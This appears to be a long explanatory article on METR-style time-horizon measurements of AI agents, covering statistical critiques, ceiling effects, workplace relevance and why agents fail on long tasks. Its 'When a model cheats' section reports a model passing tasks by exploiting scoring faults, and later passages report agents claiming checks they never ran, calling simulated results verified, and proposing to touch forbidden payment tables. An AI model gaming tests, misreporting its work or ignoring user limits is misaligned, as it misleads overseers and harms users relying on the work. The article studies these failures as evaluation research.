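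When plotted on a suitable scale, the ability scores, α, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. The straight-line method may therefore be measuring general ability at software tasks and expressing it in minutes, and those minutes are wrong in the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the steady upward trend, which still holds as a trend in ability.

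Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about language models, rejects time as a measure of difficulty altogether. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the tasks and judged METR's technical report mostly responsible, but thought the whole exercise had a flawed premise. One task has a 3,000-word specification for code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, and they found it odd to reduce such a task to the 23 hours 37 minutes that experts took on average.

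Barry concedes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. Still, Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts AI success well across METR's suite as a whole, and poorly only in the flat region. That is decent evidence for using it on software tasks of up to about a day, but it doesn't settle what happens with longer ones. The curve could be flat again between one day and one week, or unusually steep, and extrapolating from shorter tasks can't show which.

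*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and similarly limits its claims. It uses the logistic curve for convenience, makes no claim about how a model's reasoning fails, and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark.

### The top of the scale

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to estimate it. The current suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length.

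In a simplified example, a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person ten hours, and solves 13 of them, or 65%. If its success curve is known to have the same slope as Opus 4.5's, the best estimate of its horizon is 29 hours. But with only 20 tasks, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 44% to 86%, which corresponds to horizons from about 7 hours to about 220. The upper end is so high because the curve is shallow, so a modest change in the success rate moves the horizon by several doublings. The model also attempted no tasks longer than ten hours, which would help show where the horizon lies.

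Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours is lopsided in the same way. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower limit, "at least 16 hours". A future model that solved nearly every task would get much the same result whether its true horizon was 30 hours or 300.

Near the ceiling, a few tasks can also change the estimate. Witkin worries that models may have seen some solutions during training, since HCAST's developers reported that about a third of its tasks have public solutions. Barry recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of the suite that METR counts as public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some of them upward, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7.

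Four research tasks from RE-Bench account for most of that drop. Opus 4.5 solved them in anywhere from none to half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved three of them every time and the fourth in 86% of attempts. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the scores are genuine and that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems. His check can't fully answer the objection from Witkin, who counts more tasks with public solutions than METR does. But even if every score is genuine, these four tasks changed the measured horizon by several hours.

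There is also evidence that the ceiling hid real ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, pointed out that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, and the results, though imperfect, were better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. But the projects had unusually precise specifications, so they don't show that agents could do most work of that length. Cotra also predicted that her colleagues might struggle to make tasks long enough to measure the models of late 2026.

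METR's second suite, TH2, from November 2026, has longer tasks, and the best models fail them often enough for METR to find an upper limit again. But most of the human times are now estimates, as they were for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1. Adding tasks reduces the effect of the experts' errors if those errors are independent, but not if experts tend to overestimate week-long jobs in general. The longest tasks in the new suite are also the most likely to be overestimates, for the same reason as before.

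So TH2 is probably more reliable for comparing the length of tasks GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.6 can do than for establishing whether Astra's horizon is really a week. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update says that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure."

### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same tests but differed in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

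The estimate is 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The 71-hour figure is consistent with leaving those runs out. The highest result is about 25 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. None of Barry's statistical corrections changes the estimate by nearly as much. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

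The effect is so large because the suite has few long tasks. A model's failures on those tasks lower the curve at long task lengths. If enough of those failures become successes, the curve barely drops within the suite's range, and the estimated 50% point falls far beyond the longest task.

For someone who wants the work done, a run that cheats is a failure, so the relevant horizon is 11 hours. That figure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs that cheat avoids this problem, but it makes the horizon too long if models cheat most on tasks that are too hard for them, because the remaining runs are then disproportionately on tasks they could manage. METR could learn more by repairing the faulty tasks and running them again, though it would have to do this whenever a new model found a new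 fault.

### The meaning of 50%

When METR released its result for Mythos Preview, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that the chart requires success on only 50% of tasks, not "100 or 99 or even 90." He argued that a graph at that level doesn't address the main weakness of language models, which is unreliability. He also disputed that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because it still had plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%.

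Marcus is right about what the number means, but his argument doesn't show that reliability has stood still. The 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one. Barry's corrections also mostly raise the 80% horizons and lower the 50% ones. After he removes the estimated noise, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about one-sixth of its 50% horizon, compared with about one-tenth in the published results.

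His remark about the remaining room also suggests a practical use for the 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's was about four hours, well within the range of METR's task lengths. METR can therefore test a very strong model on tasks both shorter and longer than its 80% horizon, even when it can no longer do so for the 50% horizon. The estimate is still rough, since the choice of curve can change Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two.

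METR's data can't support a horizon at a 95% or 99% success rate. Extending the original curves to 95% gives about two minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and nearly four for GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 more reliable even though it is the older model. That order depends entirely on the slopes of the two curves, and Barry's comparison suggests that the difference between the slopes is largely noise.

A tester would have to see an agent complete 59 independent tasks of a given length in a row to be 95% confident that it succeeds at more than 95% of such tasks. Showing a success rate above 99% with the same confidence would take 299 tasks, but METR's whole suite has only 228, and their lengths range from one second to 30 hours.

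Running the same tasks more often wouldn't make the measured horizons much more reliable. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI system either succeeded every time at a task or failed every time. If the runs were independent, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. A tenth attempt at a task therefore gives little information about how the system would do on a new one.

People would also struggle to meet the 99% standard. Barry cites research suggesting that they fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts. A useful test at that level would need people to attempt the same tasks, to show what success rate is realistic.

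## Do the measured horizons hold for everyday work?

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which makes them unlike most jobs. According to METR's own list of the differences, which Witkin quotes, automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how much sensible judgement it calls for. None of the tasks involve working with or competing against anyone else, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks, that it isn't always clear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

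Suppose a manager asks a programmer to tidy up a company's billing code. The programmer has to find out who relies on the code, which oddities are mistakes and which an important customer asked for, and when to stop. A benchmark version would supply a specification and a set of tests, so most of those questions would already be settled. METR found in its first study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

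There is now some evidence about how success on METR's tasks relates to success elsewhere. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, which would follow if the two kinds of success were unrelated.

### Other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the organisation's time-horizon measure to existing benchmarks from other fields. METR reports similar exponential trends across domains, but different absolute horizons. The software horizon was then about an hour and a half. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and understanding videos were roughly similar, but the horizon for operating an ordinary computer was about a hundred times shorter, at around a minute.

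The benchmark for computer use was OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on a desktop computer. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay from about the same period, puts the median time people need for these tasks at 112 seconds. People succeeded on about 73% of them and the best AI systems on a little over 40%. The systems failed more than half of these two-minute tasks when they could already do about half of METR's one-hour software tasks. But the essay also says that AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

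These scores are from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current agents use a computer. The gap still matters because, if both horizons grow at the same rate, it becomes a fixed delay. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the lagging field reaches any given horizon 27 months after software does. If they double every seven months, the delay is nearly four years. The comparison is also rougher than METR's main measurement, since the other benchmarks weren't designed for it. For example, length is a poor guide to how hard it is to answer a question about a video.

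Horizons in cybersecurity have grown at least as fast as in METR's suite. The UK AI Security Institute measures horizons on its own cyber tasks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported progress ahead of the earlier trend. But cybersecurity is a limited test of whether METR's results carry over to other work, because METR's suite already includes it and an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

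Growth may well be slower where answers are harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that developers have deliberately targeted these fields, where a program can verify an answer, and that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up in the same way. It found no such acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule out a change.

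### Code that passes the tests

Even in software, work can pass automated tests without being good enough to use. METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project's code, to review changes by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and whether the change fits the rest of the project.

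Reviewers' rejections have a large effect on a time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 passes about 71% of METR's one-hour tasks. If reviewers rejected half of the successful attempts, the rate would drop to about 35%. If they rejected half at every task length, no agent could get more than 50% of its work accepted, however short the task, so none would have an 80% horizon. In practice the rejection rate probably depends on length, since a one-line fix gives a maintainer fewer reasons to object than a new feature does.

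The half of the changes that maintainers rejected were not necessarily useless. Maintainers also reject human programmers' first attempts, which the programmers then revise, and an agent could often revise its work too if it got the same comments. But someone has to read the code and write the comments, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. METR reports that in separate follow-up work, agents' performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

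### Requests from staff at AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on requests from its own researchers, broken down by month and task length. It updated the figures in November. For each group of tasks, the company estimated how long the work would have taken a person and how often the agents finished it on their own. These requests are much closer to everyday work than benchmark tasks are, because the researchers wanted the results and hadn't designed the tasks to be easy to score.

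The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's own figures. The horizons below them come from METR's formula, applied as if every task in a group had the same length, in the middle of that group's range (about 2 hours 50 minutes for the first group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the second).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
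| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The October curve starts much lower than Claude Opus 4.5's curve on METR's tasks but falls about as steeply. The 50% horizon it implies is about an eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's figures also cover other models.

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The lowest rate was 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI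 claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Coding dominates METR's suite, yet it was one of the agents' weaker areas at OpenAI, so unfamiliar kinds of work can't easily explain the low overall rates. More likely, code for a large, changing company system is harder to get right than code for a self-contained exercise.

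### Nine hours or sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

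Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly, because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The calculation in the table gives 16 minutes without that adjustment, but it extrapolates from two groups of long tasks to very short ones, so the match is partly luck. OpenAI's reported results seem to support an 80% horizon of well under an hour.

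Naam then compares these horizons with benchmark estimates that are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or about nine hours and six hours. METR didn't measure either one. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score based on many tests, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours, 15 times the shorter horizon Naam gives for OpenAI. That gap is still large, but it is less than half the one Naam reports for OpenAI, and it involves a different company's model.

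Much of the remaining gap could come from how OpenAI and METR time human work. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, while METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, and the same ratio applies, its 16-minute tasks would take METR's contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Mythos Preview's four hours falls within that range. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold and argues that it is too small to explain the gaps. He is right about his ratios of 33 and 41, but the effect may explain the ratio of 15 based on METR's measurements.

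Impossible requests also shorten an 80% horizon a lot. Suppose one in ten of researchers' requests were impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the possible ones, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On a curve as steep as the October one, the agent reaches 8 to 1 only on tasks about a third as long as those where it reaches 4 to 1. METR screens its tasks for faults, so this affects its figures much less. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for the problem, but its size depends on how many bad requests he assumes there were.

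A changing mix of tasks makes the trend harder to read. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If an agent manages 80% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, and the share of hard requests rises from a half to three-quarters, its overall success rate drops from 55% to about 43% without the agent getting any worse. A shift like this would hide real progress. The success rate could also rise without the agent improving, if researchers learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them.

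The same data can support different views of growth. In the table, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. The nearly flat 80% horizon fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest. But it depends on the March curve being steeper than the October one. If both curves had the same slope, the 80% horizon would rise from about 7 minutes to 28, doubling every three and a half months. Naam's case that the horizon inside these companies is short is therefore stronger than his case that the gap is widening.

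METR doesn't count work that an agent finishes with a little help, and neither do OpenAI's November figures. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report. If the same was true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of their successes, so they would have finished more than 70% in total, with or without help. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. It also doesn't show how much work the researchers saved, since an intervention might be a single sentence or an hour of debugging.

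The researchers evidently find the agents valuable. They were asked in separate questions how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

The companies' figures are a better guide than METR's for deciding which tasks to leave to an agent unsupervised, because they come from actual requests and the 80% standard is closer to what most people would accept. They don't show that METR is wrong about its own tasks. They also cover only research at companies that build AI, so an accountant or a hospital manager would have to guess how far they apply.

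### Tasks that call for judgement

In the tasks discussed so far, someone can tell fairly soon whether the work is good. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR also includes tasks where that is harder. In one, a model has to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. A good evaluation must measure something that matters, resist cheating and be neither too easy nor too hard for future models. No program can check all that, and the designer may not know whether the evaluation is good until other people have used it for months.

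Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are compatible only if a design can pass the bar without being one METR would use. The models have improved, but a rise of one or two grades isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

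Models do worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) used a collection called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) to test conceptual reasoning in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The evaluation also included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors in the speedrun can time a run to see whether a change has helped, while someone judging an argument can rely only on their own reasoning and perhaps other people's opinions.

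These results suggest that the time a task takes people doesn't fully capture how hard it is for AI. Reading an argument and scoring it should take a person far less than a week, so it would count as a short task on METR's scale. If models can do half of a set of week-long coding tasks and still trail people at this, the difficulty comes from the lack of a clear answer rather than the task's length. It also means that models' time horizons on checkable tasks could grow without their judgement improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

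Research combines both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers during training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

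Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, engineering didn't hold the agents back. In both cases the code ran and the experiments finished, so a benchmark that scored only those things would have counted two successes.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agent use grew across the phases between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves, and it's impossible to tell which from usage figures.

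The researchers' answers to OpenAI point towards the first explanation. According to iXBT, they still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, said an agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers are assessing their own importance, so they may overstate it. Another pre-training specialist thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

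## Why do AI systems fail more often on longer tasks?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps an agent can manage at a success rate of s:

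n = ln s / ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its test score. But it removes nine-tenths of the errors, so the agent can complete tasks ten times as long. A model that starts at 99% can double the length of task it completes by reaching only about 99.5%, then double it again at 99.75% and again at 99.88%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to slow on tests of short tasks while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

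The formula assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake, but fixing mistakes can lengthen its horizon as much as making fewer of them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective accuracy of 99.9% per step, which raises the length of task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. Ord suggested that this rate stays roughly constant for each agent.

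A constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing the first day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both days' work. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering when one fails.

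The model can be tested against METR's data. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times its 50% horizon. Ord's best example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio, 0.25, is reasonably close to the prediction given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much worse. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is only 0.09 times its 50% horizon of 289 minutes. A half-life of 289 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and 94% success on 27-minute tasks. The half-life model also underestimates success on long tasks, predicting 32% at eight hours, compared with 43% on METR's fitted curve.

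The curve-fitting problems that Barry found at METR may explain part of this mismatch. But even his noise-corrected ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is about one-sixth, half of what a constant hazard rate predicts.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A curve that starts low and falls slowly is what you'd expect if agents failed mostly near the beginning and became safer as they went on. Hamilton (2026) tested this possibility with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model:

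S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

- S(t) is the chance of completing a task with human task time t.
- λ (lambda) sets the overall time scale.
- k sets how the hazard changes. It is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the estimates of k were below 1 for every model. A k below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. He put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the risk drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far. Newer models had a lower risk throughout, but their k had hardly changed.

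Even this model doesn't fully account for Opus 4.5. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other agents. He also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, though the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons only a twentieth as long.

A deeper problem, which Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper, is that the average risk of failure can fall with task length even if the risk is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, while the other half are hard, and it has a 10% chance. It completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. From these averages alone, the risk appears to drop from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, because nearly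 all the two-hour tasks the agent completes are easy.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem affects METR's curves generally. If a logistic curve's 80% horizon is no longer than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, so even a more precise curve wouldn't show that the risk falls within a task. GPT-5 and o3 have steeper curves in Zhao's fits to METR's original suite. Those curves don't meet the condition, and in his model only rising hazards could produce them.

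Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a two-hour task twice as to complete one four-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is more likely to complete the two short runs, because neither reaches the riskier later stretch. If the risk falls, the agent is less likely to complete them, because it has to get through the risky beginning twice. Zhao used METR's public records of individual runs to compare the chance that two runs both succeed with the chance that one run succeeds on a longer task.

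None of Zhao's main estimates showed a falling hazard with 95% confidence. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the estimates based on runs from different batches all pointed to a rising hazard. On the newer suite, only three of the five models that Zhao could test this way had a clearly rising hazard, and none of the ten strongest models did when he used all pairs of runs but only the tasks with measured human times.

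These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. They also depend on treating a long task as a short one that goes on for longer. If each minute of a long task is harder for AI, the hazard would appear to rise even if agents didn't get worse as they worked. Zhao's analysis therefore removes the main support for Ord's revised view but doesn't show that the opposite is true.

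### Failing with the plan in hand

Long tasks usually require planning and knowledge as well as endurance. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that removed the need for planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 37 and "chair" is −12, the total should be 37 after the first word and 25 after the second. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

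The test covered models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge or planning from them.

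The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make the later turns wrong. Accuracy probably fell because the growing transcript was harder to use, or because the mistakes in it led to more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of earlier errors by replacing the model's previous answers in the transcript with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript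 full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. The effect also appeared in larger models.

Recent models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes and could do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If each model's accuracy was constant, those lengths correspond to about 99.84% and 99.97% accuracy per step, so a difference of 0.13 percentage points made GPT-5's run nearly five times as long.

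The experiment is the clearest evidence that length alone causes failures, since every step is as easy as the first. It also weakens the argument that failing at long puzzles shows models can't reason. But looking up numbers is far simpler than an agent's usual work, where more reasoning may help less. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents' failures, cites a study of ten agents in which additional reasoning didn't reliably improve results. That study suggested that extra reasoning stops helping once the agent's context can't usefully hold any more.

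### Longer tasks on computers and phones

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their benchmark, HORIZON, either adds necessary steps to a task, such as more filters in a database query, or joins separate tasks together. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may then have to line up spheres without knocking the cubes over. The team collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly to compare GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

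In HORIZON's results, success held up fairly well over the first extensions to a task and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later for operating systems and databases. Robot tasks got much harder with even a small extension. This pattern suggests that later additions are riskier than earlier ones, because if each addition multiplied the success rate by the same number, the largest losses would come first. However, the longer tasks also have more nested decisions, so they aren't simply more of the same work.

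Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AppSim-Bench*, tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, such as sending a message or ordering food. Human annotators recorded how many steps each task needs. All 19 agents did worse on the tasks of 6 to 10 steps than on shorter ones, and worse again on longer ones. These are the results for five of them:

| Agent | Up to 5 steps | 6 to 10 steps | 11 steps or more |
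|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 52% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 16% | 7% |

Opus 4.7 failed 41% of very short tasks. If those failures were random slips, its success rate should have dropped steeply in the next group. For example, if the short tasks took four steps on average and the medium ones eight, its success rate would have fallen from 59% to 35%. It fell only to 54%, so most of the failures on short tasks must have come from features of the particular tasks. One of the hardest kinds required the agent to apply a numerical cutoff while searching, and the best agent completed only 43% of those, whatever their length. Every agent failed the same 29% of the tasks in the benchmark.

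Some failures on long tasks happen because the agent gets stuck. Feng and colleagues limited each run to 50 actions, and fewer than one in 200 of the runs that reached this limit succeeded. In 83% of the runs that reached it, the agent had repeated the same action at least three times in a row. But Opus 4.7 reached the limit only 33 times in the whole benchmark, while it failed about 97 of the 135 longest tasks. It presumably ended most of those failed runs itself, with the task unfinished or done wrongly.

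### Losing track, and not noticing

An agent needs to know what it has been asked to do, what it has done and what it has found out. Researchers call this information the task state. In one example from HORIZON, an agent scrolled through a long list of a project's contributors and lost the numbers it had read at the top because they no longer fitted in its context window.

Agents also ignore text that is still in their context. In another of HORIZON's examples, a user told an agent never to touch the part of a database that held payments. Much later, while tidying up, the agent proposed deleting an index on the payment tables, even though the instruction was still in its context.

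Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test that comes close to isolating this problem. Web agents completed 40% to 50% of a set of tasks, but less than 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a longer interaction, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. They failed mostly by losing track of the objective or getting stuck in loops.

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", studied 95 other failed runs from two public collections to find out when such errors begin. The first error that led to the failure was a bad decision despite adequate information in 42% of cases, and in 26% the agent had made something up, such as a check it never carried out. This first error typically came 18% of the way through the run. If fatal errors arrived at a constant rate on tasks with an even chance of success, the typical one would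 come about 42% of the way through a failed run. Errors therefore seem to cluster near the start, when the agent forms its plan and first beliefs. But a failed run can continue long after the fatal error, which makes the error look earlier when its position is measured as a share of the run.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence of the error appeared in the record before the run ended. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances it had used to check a list of gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

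When agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or changed the plan, but kept the false belief that had caused it. None of the responses fully removed the error. However, the study covers only failed runs, and a run in which the agent corrected its error would probably have succeeded, so the result probably understates how often agents recover. Even in this sample, the researchers found agents that repaired one real mistake before another ruined the result. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and the paper reports no check of its annotations by a human. In the runs that already had a human label for where the error began, Claude's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

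A better harness can prevent some of these failures. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps the task state in a separate record and assigns the next subtask. An executor carries out that subtask with a fresh context. An auditor, which can look at files and screens but not change them, then checks what actually happened. The manager marks work as complete only if the auditor confirms it.

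This raised success on the WeaveBench benchmark from 52% to 81%, with the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, in all three roles. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 70% to 77%. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, it rose only from 3% to 8%. The model's weights were unchanged, so the old harness must have caused some of the earlier failures. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better records, how much from checking and how much from splitting up the work.

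### Do errors become less consistent?

An agent that fails a long task five times might make the same mistake each time or five different ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes these cases by dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

When a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times, bias is its tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is its tendency to switch between answers. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, the total error is 0.10 and the error-incoherence is 60%.

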